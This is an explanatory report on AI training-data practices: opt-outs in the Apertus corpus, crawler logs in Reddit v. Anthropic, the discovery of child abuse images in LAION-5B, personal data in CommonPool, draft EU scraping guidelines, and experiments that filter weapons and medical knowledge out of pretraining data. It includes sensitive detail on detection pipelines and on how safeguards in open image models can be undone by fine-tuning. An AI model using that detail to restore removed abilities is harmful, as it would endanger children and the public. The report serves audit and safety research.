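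Frontier models are even further ahead, but most of these tests are now too easy to measure the gap. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026), a Swiss engineer who works with Apertus says version 1.0 was already about two years behind the best US models at launch. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". However, the smaller Apertus 1.5 outscored Google Translate and Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of especially hard translations, though it scored only 1.32%.

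These comparisons can't show that missing data explains the whole gap, because the companies behind the stronger models also differ in computing power, synthetic data and post-training. OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, also has public training data, and its 32-billion-parameter version beats the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.5 on most of the knowledge tests.

A controlled experiment by Dongyang Fan and colleagues, some of whom worked on Apertus, gives a better estimate. They trained small models with and without pages from sites that had opted out by January 2025, and found that leaving those pages out caused almost no loss of general knowledge. Excluding major publishers did make the models worse at biomedicine. Opt-outs therefore seem to explain little of Apertus's general weakness, at least at the scale the researchers tested.

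### What outsiders can check in an open corpus

A publisher can search Apertus's training datasets to find out whether they include its articles. On the EU form for Apertus 1.5, the developers answered "Yes" to the question about crawlers but named no crawler and listed no domains. The same omission makes OpenAI's form unhelpful to publishers, but anyone can download Apertus's data and count the domains. This helps explain why the AI Accountability Lab still gave the Apertus form an A+ for usefulness.

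Outside researchers can also test the Apertus filters, because the team released its toxicity classifiers and the code that prepared the text for version 1.0. They could run the classifiers on the original datasets, then have people label random samples of the removed and kept documents to estimate the filter's precision and recall. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published those figures for the safety filtering of its current models. Researchers could also run a different classifier, such as one for weapons research, to see what the toxicity filter missed.

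Checks of this kind have already found widespread mistakes in licence labels. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a collective of volunteer researchers, audited more than 1,800 public text datasets. It found that popular hosting sites listed no licence for about 70% of them, and that more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. A developer who relied on those labels could break a licence without knowing it.

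The Apertus documents contain smaller errors that are easy to find. The EU form makes a harmless mistake in listing Mozilla's Common Voice recordings under an attribution licence, when Mozilla has placed them in the public domain. The form also describes a strict policy of excluding share-alike licences, which require people to publish adaptations on the same terms. But Apertus 1.5 builds on Apertus 1.0, whose training data included Wikipedia, which uses a share-alike licence.

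A more serious problem is that Apertus 1.5 may have missed recent opt-outs. Xu and colleagues write that if an owner opts out "this year", they also exclude earlier copies of the page. According to the EU form, however, Apertus 1.5 used the same January 2025 robots.txt list as version 1.0, although its training data run to April 2026. If the form is right, an owner who first blocked AI crawlers in the summer of 2025 may still have older pages in the corpus. That owner could check the published data.

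Even an open developer can be wrong about what it is training on. Xu and colleagues had to discard their first training run for the smaller model partly because its data was missing the best English web text, the mathematics and the code. The files were spread across staff members' personal directories, and no single list covered them all. The team did not notice until the model's scores fell. A closed developer could make the same mistake and publish an inaccurate summary in good faith.

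### How much of the web has opted out

Open and closed developers rely on the same robots.txt files, and website owners' use of them changed quickly after ChatGPT appeared. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) traced the restrictions on about 14,000 web domains for the Data Provenance Initiative. Between 2023 and 2024, robots.txt files came to fully restrict about 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used dataset made from a 2019 crawl, and at least 28% of those from its largest and best-maintained sources.

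Terms of service restricted crawling for a much larger share of C4, 45%. Apertus honours robots.txt but does not check terms of service. Checking them would presumably have made its 8% loss of English text several times larger. Software can read a robots.txt file in milliseconds, but terms of service run to pages of legal prose. The two also often conflict, for example when a site's owner forbids AI training in the terms but never edits the robots.txt file.

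Owners also make mistakes in the files. Longpre and colleagues found sites that had blocked crawler names such as "anthropic-ai" but not ClaudeBot, the name Anthropic's crawler actually used. They also found that owners blocked OpenAI's crawlers much more often than other developers' crawlers, probably more because OpenAI is well known than because of its conduct. Similarly, the lower opt-out rate that the Apertus team found outside English may mean that fewer owners know how to object, rather than that more of them agree.

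These figures are from 2024 and early 2025, so they say little about how many sites restrict AI crawlers now.

### Server logs and *Reddit v. Anthropic*

Website owners can check whether a crawler obeys robots.txt without access to anyone's training data. A web server logs the time of each request, the page requested, and the visitor's IP address and stated name. If robots.txt bars ClaudeBot from a page and the log later shows a request for that page under ClaudeBot's name, either ClaudeBot ignored the file or another visitor used its name. The owner can often tell which by checking the IP address, if the company that runs the crawler publishes the addresses it uses.

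Reddit used this kind of evidence when it sued Anthropic in San Francisco Superior Court on 4 June 2025. In July 2024 an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had blocked its crawler from Reddit in mid-May and had given it no Reddit addresses after that, according to PPC Land's *Reddit files lawsuit against Anthropic over unauthorized Claude AI training*. Reddit says it logged more than 100,000 visits by Anthropic's bots in the following months. Anthropic told Ghaffary (2025), in *Reddit Sues Anthropic, Says AI Company Exploited User Data*, that it disagrees with Reddit's claims and will defend itself "vigorously".

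If the logs are accurate and the requests came from Anthropic, the requests are hard to reconcile with a working block list. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic trained on Reddit posts. The 100,000 requests over about eleven months average roughly 300 a day, far too few to copy a site as large as Reddit. Ghaffary describes them as attempts to gain access, and any request that Reddit's server refused would have supplied no text. Anthropic could also have obtained Reddit posts without visiting the site, for example from Common Crawl, and Reddit's logs would not show it.

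According to The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude*, Reddit's complaint also cites past Anthropic research that listed more than 40 Reddit forums as high-quality sources, which is further evidence that Anthropic valued its content. Reddit also argues that licensing protects users' privacy. Companies that license its data get a tool that tells them when a user deletes a post, so that they can delete it too, while companies that scrape the site get no such notice. This is one of the better arguments that licensing protects people, though it may not hold once a model has learned from the post.

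### Scarcity, age and language

Text that meets Common Pile's standard is scarce. Kandpal and colleagues had 8 terabytes of it but still had to repeat some sources many times to reach 2 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of what Reflection AI used for Beam. Copyright lasts for decades, so most books in the public domain are about a century old. They contain nothing about modern medicine or computing, and some express attitudes that a developer would not want a chatbot to learn. Newer openly licensed text is mostly code, official documents and research. Common Pile is also overwhelmingly in English.

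Relying on opt-outs gives developers much more text, which is how Apertus could cover so many languages. But news sites, forums and other sources of fresh, well-edited or conversational writing are disproportionately likely to opt out, so the percentages understate the loss. Apertus filters toxic text in only nine languages, so the least common languages get the fewest checks.

### Permission and dangerous knowledge

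Hernández-Cano and colleagues present honoring opt-outs, removing personal data and filtering toxic text as safety measures, arguing that anyone can undo an open-weight model's post-training. That is a good reason to remove dangerous information from the corpus, but none of the three measures targets it.

The test results support this. On WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, the Apertus models score between 51% and 57%, about twice the score expected from guessing. Xu and colleagues list the test under "No Preferred Direction", so they were not trying to lower the score. Common Pile has the same weakness, because many biologists publish papers under open licences.

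For images and audio, the Apertus team mostly relied on filtering by the datasets' publishers. The team also blocked downloads from addresses on security blacklists, but Xu and colleagues say this was not a comprehensive scan for sexual or violent content. One of the datasets the team used is a selection of 12 million images from LAION, a family of datasets in which investigators had found images of child abuse.

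## LAION-5B: abuse images and personal data found in a public dataset

In 2022 the German nonprofit LAION released LAION-5B, an index of about 5.85 billion images on the public web. Developers trained the image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney on parts of it. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, reported that some of the links in LAION-5B led to images of child sexual abuse. LAION withdrew the dataset.

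### Links, captions and safety scores

Each entry in LAION-5B gave an image's web address, caption and dimensions, but not the image itself. It also included a few scores, such as the probability, according to LAION's classifier, that the image was "unsafe" (mainly pornographic). LAION took the addresses and captions from Common Crawl. People who trained on the dataset first ran a program that downloaded the images from the websites hosting them.

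LAION could therefore say that it distributed no illegal images. But a developer who downloaded the whole dataset would almost certainly have stored some, as Thiel says in 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

LAION knew about the risk. Its lead engineer wrote in a public chat in 2021 that the team had tried to remove abuse images but "there's no guarantee all of them are out". *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) interviews Thiel about what went wrong. LAION had used a machine-learning model to compare images with a list of unwanted terms, some of which made little sense. For example, "underaged" is a legal category that such a model does not really recognise. Thiel thinks LAION could have removed every known abuse image if it had consulted a child-protection organisation.

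### A search without viewing the images

Viewing or possessing these images is a crime in the US, even for most researchers. Thiel therefore designed a search in which nobody at Stanford had to look at one. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, combined several techniques (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material):

1. He took the entries that LAION's classifier had scored as most likely unsafe and sent their addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetches each image and compares its hash, of the kind that survives small changes, with those of known abuse images.
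2. He sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images. They confirmed the real matches and weeded out the false ones.
3. He searched for images similar to the confirmed ones, using numerical representations of their content. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates to send to PhotoDNA.
4. He ran images that PhotoDNA did not recognise through a classifier from Thorn, a child-safety nonprofit, which looks for abuse images that nobody has catalogued. The Canadian centre checked the top results.
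5. He compared hashes in LAION's own metadata with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. These were exact hashes, which stop matching if anyone alters the file at all.

Without the human check in step 2, any harmless photo that PhotoDNA wrongly matched would have led the similarity search in step 3 to return more harmless photos like it.

Thiel recalls that PhotoDNA accepted five images a second by default. At that rate, checking the whole dataset would have taken about 37 years, so he started with the most suspicious entries.

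Thiel found 3,226 suspected abuse images, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them. He considers this a significant undercount. About 30% of the links he checked were already dead, the hash lists were incomplete, and LAION's classifier could have given some abuse images a low score. His "gut feeling" was that the real number was two to five times what he found.

### The cleaned re-release

In August 2024, LAION (2024) published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with about 5.5 billion entries. It had compared its hashes and links with 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with 3,114 more from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose children's private information.

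LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to abuse images known to its partners, but that is too strong, because it matched exact hashes and could have missed a resized copy of a known image. LAION also says the figure refutes claims that there were many thousands. That doesn't follow, because the matching also could not have found an image that nobody had catalogued. The two child-protection bodies' lists produced at most 1,147 of the matches, so at least 1,089 came only from Thiel's list, which was far smaller but presumably drew on his broader search.

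LAION also complained that it learned of the findings from Bloomberg, a day before publication, rather than from Stanford. The complaint is reasonable, because an earlier private warning would have let LAION withdraw the links sooner.

If LAION had removed only the links to abuse images, anyone could have found those links by comparing the cleaned dataset with the original. LAION therefore removed millions of other entries too. One version leaves out 65 million entries that had both an unsafe score above 0.95 and suspicious keywords. A stricter version lowers the threshold to 0.45 to exclude most pornography, and leaves out 176 million entries, about 3% of the original.

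The re-release did not change models already trained on the old data. Thiel told Hendrix that most of the harm lies in those models, and he recommended that websites stop distributing versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lack safety measures. Stability AI, which funded LAION-5B, told 404 Media that its own models used a filtered subset of the data and that another company had released version 1.5.

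Thiel could do this work only because LAION had published its dataset. His team scanned no other dataset for the report, so others may contain such images too, as Fortune (2023) pointed out. Thiel suspects that closed models have the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders cannot check them in this way.

### New images and combined concepts

Many online platforms check images against hash lists when users upload them. An image can stay online if someone posted it before the platform started checking, or before investigators added it to a list. Thiel thinks this explains many of the abuse images he found on mainstream sites. Re-LAION-5B could also contain images that investigators identified later, because LAION checked it against lists from July 2024.

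Classifiers can catch new images, but a general pornography filter is a poor substitute for a specialised one. Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025) warns that general filters may miss features typical of abuse images, such as low production quality intended to hide where they were made.

Even a perfect filter for abuse images might not stop an image generator from producing them, because generators can combine concepts they learned separately. A model trained on pictures of astronauts and pictures of horses can draw an astronaut riding a horse. Similarly, a model trained on pornography and ordinary photographs of children may be able to generate abuse images even if its training data contained none. Thiel acknowledges in the report, as quoted by 404 Media, that the abuse images in LAION-5B may not have drastically changed what models could produce "above and beyond the model's ability to combine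 the concepts". Thiel adds that they probably had some influence, and that repeated images of the same victims are a particular concern.

This is why child-safety groups want developers to keep images of children and adult sexual content out of the same training data. A developer could remove either one, but removing the sexual content seems better for a general image generator, since a model trained without images of children could not illustrate a school textbook.

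The problem undermines the second premise of the filtering argument, that a model trained without the harmful content lacks the harmful ability. Separating the two kinds of image should help. But the third premise, that nobody can easily restore the ability, is also weak for open-weight image generators, because hobbyists can fine-tune Stable Diffusion at home, and many have done so to make it better at explicit images.

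### The child-safety commitments of 2024

In April 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to a set of child-safety principles drawn up with Thorn and All Tech Is Human, an organisation that promotes responsible technology, as Thorn (2024) announced. Eleven companies have now signed. On training data, they promise to:

- avoid or mitigate data with a known risk of containing child abuse or exploitation material
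- detect and remove such material, and report confirmed abuse images to the authorities
- address the risk of having depictions of children alongside adult sexual content in the data for image, video and audio generators

The last promise is the loosest. A company could claim to address the risk without separating the two kinds of content.

The main public evidence of whether companies kept these promises is the first annual progress report, by Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*. It covers April 2024 to April 2025. Amazon, Microsoft and Stability AI referred Thorn to their own transparency reports. The other companies that train models gave these accounts:

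| Company | What it reported about training data | Figures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Was setting up hash-matching; had begun filtering sexual content from crawled images | None |
| Google | Uses hash-matching and child-safety classifiers; found abuse images in training datasets in 2025 and reported them | "A number of instances" |
| Meta | Filters all datasets except those that people have fully reviewed or that come from platforms with standard safeguards | None |
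| Metaphysic, a film-effects company | Gets data from film studios, has people review every item, and separates sexual content from depictions of children | All data audited, no abuse images found |
| Mistral AI | Removes all nudity with classifiers and avoids certain domains | All data audited, but with a general filter for sexual content |
| OpenAI | Takes steps to remove abuse images and other harmful content | None |

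Google's account of finding abuse images and reporting them before training is the best evidence that a large developer was checking its data. Anthropic was still setting up hash-matching about a year after promising to detect and remove such images. The delay was less dangerous because its models did not generate images, but the promise still covered its training data.

Meta's exception for certain platforms looks risky. Meta decides which platforms qualify partly by whether they publicly say they screen for abuse images. Some of the images Thiel found were on major platforms, including Reddit and Twitter, and screening new uploads does not remove old ones.

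Thorn did not verify any of these accounts, and it published an analysis of remaining gaps only for companies that agreed to one. For training data, those companies were Civitai, Invoke and Metaphysic. Civitai and Invoke told Thorn they had no training datasets because they do not develop their own models. So there is no published outside assessment of whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta kept these promises.

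Testing the finished models can't fill this gap. Meta told Thorn that US law forbids creating child abuse images even to test a safety system, so a company cannot ask its model for them and count how often it produces them. Thorn wants partnerships with government that would allow lawful independent testing.

### Personal data in CommonPool

Personal data are far more common than abuse images in web datasets, and much harder to define. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) looks for personal data in DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image links and captions that researchers released in 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B. The two datasets overlap substantially. CommonPool's creators intended it for academic research, and it is unclear whether any commercial model was trained on it.

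The creators expected the data to contain private information and took some precautions. Their download program blurs faces by default, using locations marked by a face detector. Users can turn the blurring off, and the markings then show them where the faces are.

In April 2025 Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the dataset, or 12.8 million entries, although about a fifth of the links no longer worked. They used software to read text inside the images and Microsoft's Presidio to flag names, addresses and identity numbers. Presidio often flagged random strings of digits as identity numbers, so the researchers checked flagged images by hand.

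Researchers found images of credit cards with names and security codes, passports, driving licences and US social security numbers. One image showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption. Some photographs contained hidden location data. In a sample of 5,000 images with location tags, 28.6% gave precise coordinates.

To estimate the number of résumés, the researchers searched the text in images for words such as "curriculum vitae". They downloaded 3,634 candidates and kept 805 that were legible and not obviously fake. For 168 of these, they found a public profile or news article that matched the résumé on at least three details, such as job title, city and graduation year. The sample was a thousandth of the dataset, so they estimated a total of about 168,000, with a 95% confidence interval of 136,000 to 200,000. They report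 the lower figure. Some of the résumés disclosed disabilities, home addresses or the birth dates of the applicant's children.

The researchers also ran Amazon's face detector, Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. It found faces in 1,445 images where CommonPool's detector had found none. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed real human faces in 854; the rest were drawings or false alarms. Scaled up to the full dataset, that gives an estimated 100 to 119 million images with faces that the download program would leave unblurred.

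Both estimates are probably low. The résumé search was mainly in English and counted only people with a findable online presence, and the face estimate leaves out images where Rekognition also missed the face. The confidence intervals account only for sampling error. However, most of the unblurred faces were smaller than 400 square pixels, so many of the people would be hard to recognise, and a model trained on a résumé will not necessarily repeat it.

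### What OpenAI and Anthropic remove

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an audit like this of its own corpus. OpenAI masks personal details with its Privacy Filter, which it claims achieved "state-of-the-art precision" in benchmark tests. OpenAI gives no figures for the filter's precision or recall in the document containing that claim. Recall matters more here, because a very precise filter could still miss most of the home addresses in a corpus.

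Anthropic describes fewer steps. According to its policy, ClaudeBot avoids password-protected pages, and preparing the data can include removing duplicates and "randomizing certain sequences". Both techniques can limit memorisation, but removing duplicates offers little protection to someone whose address appears on a single page. The policy does not describe any step that finds and masks names or addresses, and it gives no amounts.

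Both companies also rely on how the finished model behaves. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for private information, even when it is available online, but the information stays in the model.

### The draft European guidelines on scraping

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects a résumé that someone has posted online, whereas California's privacy law excludes much information that people have made public themselves. Hong and colleagues argue that California's exception would not cover some of the data in CommonPool, such as leaked documents. They also argue that people who post a résumé to find a job have not agreed to let a company train a model on it.

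On 8 July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, published draft guidelines on how the GDPR applies to scraping for generative AI. Stephenson Harwood's *Neural Network* (2026), a law firm's newsletter, summarises them. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using personal data, and developers who scrape usually rely on "legitimate interests". To do so, a developer must pass three tests:

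1. It must identify a sufficiently clear interest, such as developing a particular kind of model.
2. It must show that scraping is necessary. The Board asks whether narrower collection, synthetic data or data with identities replaced would do instead.
3. It must weigh its interest against the rights and expectations of the people in the data. The scale of collection, the type of website and any measures the site takes against scraping all count.

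A developer does not have to notify each person if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. It must still publish detailed information, including its data sources where possible and how people can exercise their rights. OpenAI's EU summary for GPT-6 Astra, which lists types of website but no domains, would do little to meet this requirement if the Board kept this wording.

The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation. A developer that scrapes billions of pages will inevitably collect some, and the Board accepts that this can happen incidentally. It cites an EU Court of Justice ruling that applied the rules to a search engine within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". But the Board rejects any general exemption for AI. It expects developers to filter before and after collection, delete sensitive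 data they identify, and test whether their models reproduce it. Such testing goes further than either company's description of its filters, because it checks the result of the filtering.

The consultation closed on 30 October, and the final guidelines may differ.

### Deleting a person's data from a trained model

Someone who wants a photograph removed must track down copies in several places. When one person found their medical records in LAION-5B, a LAION researcher replied that the website hosting them was responsible. If the website deletes the file, the link in the dataset stops working, but developers who already downloaded the image still have it, and other sites may have copies. For example, Hong and colleagues traced a document showing a social security number to a social media account in the person's name, then found that CommonPool had taken it from a different site.

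A developer can delete a document from its corpus if it can find the document. OpenAI says it does not index its training data by person. That is generally good for privacy, but makes one person's data harder to find, especially if they have a common name.

Deleting a document from the corpus does not change existing models. They have no separate record for each person that could be erased, because training on a document slightly adjusts a vast number of parameters, which other documents adjust as well. The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the document, but this is far too expensive to do for each request. Hong and colleagues also cite research suggesting that removing some personal data may lead a model to memorise some of what remains.

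Companies therefore offer remedies that fall short of deleting personal data from the model. OpenAI lets people ask it to remove their personal data from its models' outputs. Anthropic says it will make a reasonable effort to correct false statements that Claude makes about someone, but warns that this "may not always be possible" because of its models' complexity. A company can block an output only on a service it controls, so these remedies would not work for an open-weight model that other people have downloaded.

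Regulators can take the more drastic step of ordering a company to delete the whole model. 404 Media notes that the US Federal Trade Commission has set a precedent for this, particularly in cases involving children's data.

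## Anthropic's experiment in removing weapons knowledge

Nobody can cleanly remove a document's influence from a finished model, so a developer that wants a model to lack certain knowledge has to leave the relevant material out of the training data from the start. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported that they had filtered material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons out of a pretraining corpus and trained models on the rest. The models' scores on a test of hazardous knowledge fell by a third or by 2.9 percentage points, depending on how the drop is measured.

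### Six ways to spot a harmful document

The researchers compared six classification methods. Two use a "constitution", here a set of written rules about what counts as harmful CBRN content.

| Method | How it judges a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted constitutional | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, checks the document against the rules | High |
| Fine-tuned constitutional | A small model, trained on labelled examples, scores the document | Much lower |
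| Holdout loss, fine-tuned | Compares how well two models predict the document, one ordinary and one trained further on harmful text | High |
| Holdout loss, prompted | Makes the same comparison, but the second model has harmful examples in its prompt | High |
| FastText | Looks at which words and pairs of words appear | Far below the small model |
| Named entities | Measures how densely the document uses terms from a list of dangerous ones | Lowest |

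The holdout methods work because a model trained on weapons texts is better at predicting similar texts. If it predicts a document much better than the ordinary model does, the document is probably about weapons.

The researchers graded the methods on synthetic documents. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ordinary chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and counted the answers as harmless. For the harmful documents, they had a version of the same model without refusal training answer questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge.

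They graded five of the methods by F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier has an F1 score of 1, and a classifier with poor precision or poor recall scores low even if the other is excellent. The prompted classifier scored highest, at 0.96, followed by the fine-tuned one at 0.94. The researchers did not grade the list of named entities, which they designed to catch only some kinds of harm. They used the cheaper fine-tuned model on the corpus itself.

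The small model's F1 score of 0.94 depends heavily on how common harmful documents were in the test. The classifier in the first section's worked example would have an F1 of 0.97 if half the documents were harmful, but about 0.02 in the example's corpus, where only 1 in 10,000 was. The 0.94 is good evidence that the small model can tell Claude's answers about weapons from Claude's answers about ordinary science, but it is a poor guide to how much harmless web text the filter removed.

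The researchers also read samples of the text that the filter flagged and found that it matched what they wanted to remove. This is some evidence of the filter's precision on real documents, though they gave no figures. Reading flagged documents can't show how many harmful ones the filter missed.

### Training the paired models

Chen and colleagues then trained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data. They drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples. If they had only deleted documents, the second model would have had less to learn from and might have done worse for that reason alone.

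This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out one drawback of filtering. A developer that already trains on all the good text it can find could not replace what the filter removes, so it would have to train on less data or repeat some of it.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP for harmful knowledge and on MMLU's chemistry and biology questions for the useful knowledge most at risk from the filter. They also tested general knowledge, mathematics, prose and code. For multiple-choice tests, they calculated how much of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing the filtered model kept:

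relative score = (filtered accuracy − chance) / (unfiltered accuracy − chance)

A score of 1 means filtering made no difference, and 0 means the filtered model did no better than guessing. For prose and code, Anthropic measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. The score there is 2 minus the ratio of the filtered model's perplexity to the unfiltered model's, so 1 again means no change.

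The researchers tried several thresholds for removing a document. When the filter was too aggressive, performance fell most in chemistry and biology. At the threshold they chose, 0.939, the filtered model had a relative score of 0.67 on WMDP and no significant drop on any test of useful ability. They seem to have picked this threshold after seeing the results, so a new pair of models trained with the same setting might do slightly worse. The mathematics results were too noisy to show much, since filtering helped at some thresholds and hurt at others.

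### A fall of 33%, or of 2.9 points

The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the WMDP questions correctly, and the filtered model 30.8%. Guessing would score about 25%.

| | WMDP accuracy | Points above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model | 33.7% | 8.7 |
| Filtered model | 30.8% | 5.8 |
| Difference | 2.9 points | 2.9, or 33% of 8.7 |

Both figures are correct, but the unfiltered model had very little weapons knowledge. Assuming the models guessed at random when they couldn't answer a question, the unfiltered model could answer about 12 questions in every 100 and the filtered model about 8. For comparison, the unfiltered Apertus models score above 50%. The post's summary leads with the 33%, which may wrongly suggest that the unfiltered model had a lot of weapons knowledge and that filtering removed a third of it.

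The 2.9-point drop is more substantial than it may look on a 100-point scale, because even a perfect filter could have lowered this model's score by only 8.7 points. The drop is also several times larger than the margin of error on each score (±0.4 points), so it is probably real.

The relative figure is more useful for comparing filters across models of different strengths, but it can make a strong model seem safer than it is. If a frontier model scored 75% on WMDP and a filter removed a third of its advantage over guessing, it would still score 58%, far more than either of the models in this experiment. Nobody knows whether the reduction would stay at a third in a model that large, and Chen and colleagues describe the size of their own model only as "medium".

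The experiment partially supports the second premise of the filtering argument, that a model trained without the harmful content lacks the harmful ability. Filtering removed only a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The experiment also supports the fifth premise, that useful abilities survive, at least for a mild filter and a model of modest size. The researchers left the third and fourth premises to future work, and proposed measuring how much of the lost ability further training or a well-chosen prompt could restore.

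Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a more realistic test than multiple-choice questions. Participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. People with access only to the internet scored 25%, while people who could also use Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%, although all of them made critical errors. A similar trial comparing a filtered and an unfiltered model would be much better evidence for the second premise than WMDP is, but the models in the filtering experiment were probably too weak to make such a trial worthwhile.

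### When the better classifier made a worse filter

The researchers also tried combining the small model with a second classifier. In one version, they removed a document if either the small model or the list of dangerous terms flagged it. This brought no consistent improvement, perhaps because the small model already caught most documents that used those terms.

In the other version, the prompted classifier re-examined the documents that the small model had flagged. Models trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered data. This was unexpected because the prompted classifier had the best F1, so it should have kept the harmless documents and confirmed the dangerous ones for removal.

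Chen and colleagues suggest that real documents differ from the synthetic ones they used to grade the classifiers. Claude's answers to exam questions are tidy and stay on topic, while a real corpus contains scanned reports, forum arguments and long papers in which only one paragraph matters. They also suggest that harm may be hard to define in written rules, and that a model trained on labelled examples can learn distinctions that the rules leave out.

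These explanations account for a weak filter, because a second check that wrongly clears dangerous documents puts them back into the corpus. They do not explain why the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one, though the increase was slight and may be noise.

The synthetic test ranked the classifiers in the wrong order for filtering training data, and the researchers learned this only by training models. Few developers can afford to train a new model for every filter they consider, so they are likely to choose a classifier by its test score. A high F1 score on text that an AI model wrote for the test is therefore weak evidence for the first premise, that the filter finds the harmful content.

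A related weakness is that the researchers made their harmful test documents from WMDP questions and their harmless ones from MMLU questions, then judged the filtered models on the same two benchmarks. A classifier that recognises WMDP's topics well will look good at both stages, even if it misses weapons knowledge that WMDP does not cover.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Filtering whole documents works badly when the dangerous part is small, because a model can learn a lot from fragments. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on English documents in 2019 and which picked up some French from phrases quoted in them. A filter that removed only French documents would have kept those phrases.

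Rathi, who is affiliated with Anthropic and Stanford, and Radford, an independent researcher, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the related subject they wanted the models to keep learning. They trained the models on web pages selected for educational value, because models of this size learned too little medicine from ordinary web text.

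It is much harder to label tokens than documents. The word "virus" might belong to medicine or to computer security, and in "insert the catheter" all three words should count as medical, although only one is a medical term. The researchers labelled tokens in four steps:

1. They took an existing sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity down into thousands of features. Each feature responds to something fairly specific, such as references to health. Claude models described the features and picked out the medical ones, which left 600 after the researchers discarded those with unreliable descriptions.
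2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly.
3. They extended the label to neighbouring tokens that produced any response in at least one medical feature, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. This step is how whole phrases come to be labelled.
4. They used the labelled text to train a small classifier, since running the autoencoder over the entire corpus would have cost too much. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token before judging it.

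Rathi and Radford then tried two ways of keeping a model from learning the medical tokens. With *loss masking*, the model sees a medical token but is not trained to predict it. (The Goldfish loss in Apertus skips tokens in the same way.) *Removal* masks the loss too, but also replaces the token with a placeholder so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may still learn something from the medical words. Removal prevents that but leaves gaps in the text.

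To compare token filtering with document filtering, the researchers trained 521-million-parameter models on data with between 3% and 50% of the tokens filtered out. They measured how well each model predicted medical and biology papers. When both methods worsened predictions of medical papers by the same amount, token filtering consistently worsened predictions of biology papers less.

The document classifier had a higher F1 than the token classifier (0.941 against 0.894) but made the worse filter, so choosing the classifier with the higher score would again have been a mistake. The two scores are not directly comparable, because classifying a document is a different task from classifying a token.

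On two medical exams, the largest filtered models scored close to chance. Token filtering slightly reduced their scores in biology and had no noticeable effect on other sciences or the humanities. The researchers also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 grade the answers. Token-filtered models gave answers about 10 times less correct than the unfiltered model's. One model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". These results support the second premise more strongly than the fall in WMDP scores does, but they concern medicine, a large subject with a distinctive vocabulary. Weapons knowledge is a much smaller subject and overlaps more with the legitimate science around it.

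A model also needs to respond sensibly when someone asks about a subject it never learned. Rathi and Radford found that removing tokens from the training data made a model easier to train to refuse such questions. After the same refusal training, it refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, and it rarely refused ordinary ones. The model trained on filtered documents generalised poorly, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers suspect that the token-filtered model learned to refuse questions containing unfamiliar words. It could not reliably tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to make it refuse one removed subject and discuss another.

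### Larger models and imperfect labels

The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. The gap widens with more compute because filtered models improve in medicine more slowly than unfiltered ones.

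The figure of 7,000 probably overstates how well the method works, because filtering acts directly on a model's ability to predict medical text. The exams and health questions are fairer tests, but the researchers could use them only with the largest models, so the evidence that the effect grows with model size comes from text prediction.

The trend may not continue to the size of frontier models either. The largest model in the experiment had less than a quarter as many parameters as the smaller Apertus model. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from pages it finds with a search tool. The fourth premise would then fail.

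When the researchers deliberately flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by lowering the filter's threshold until it removed nearly all the medical text, along with much harmless text. A large enough model can still learn the harmless subjects from what remains, but in the experiment such aggressive filtering made the models worse at everything.

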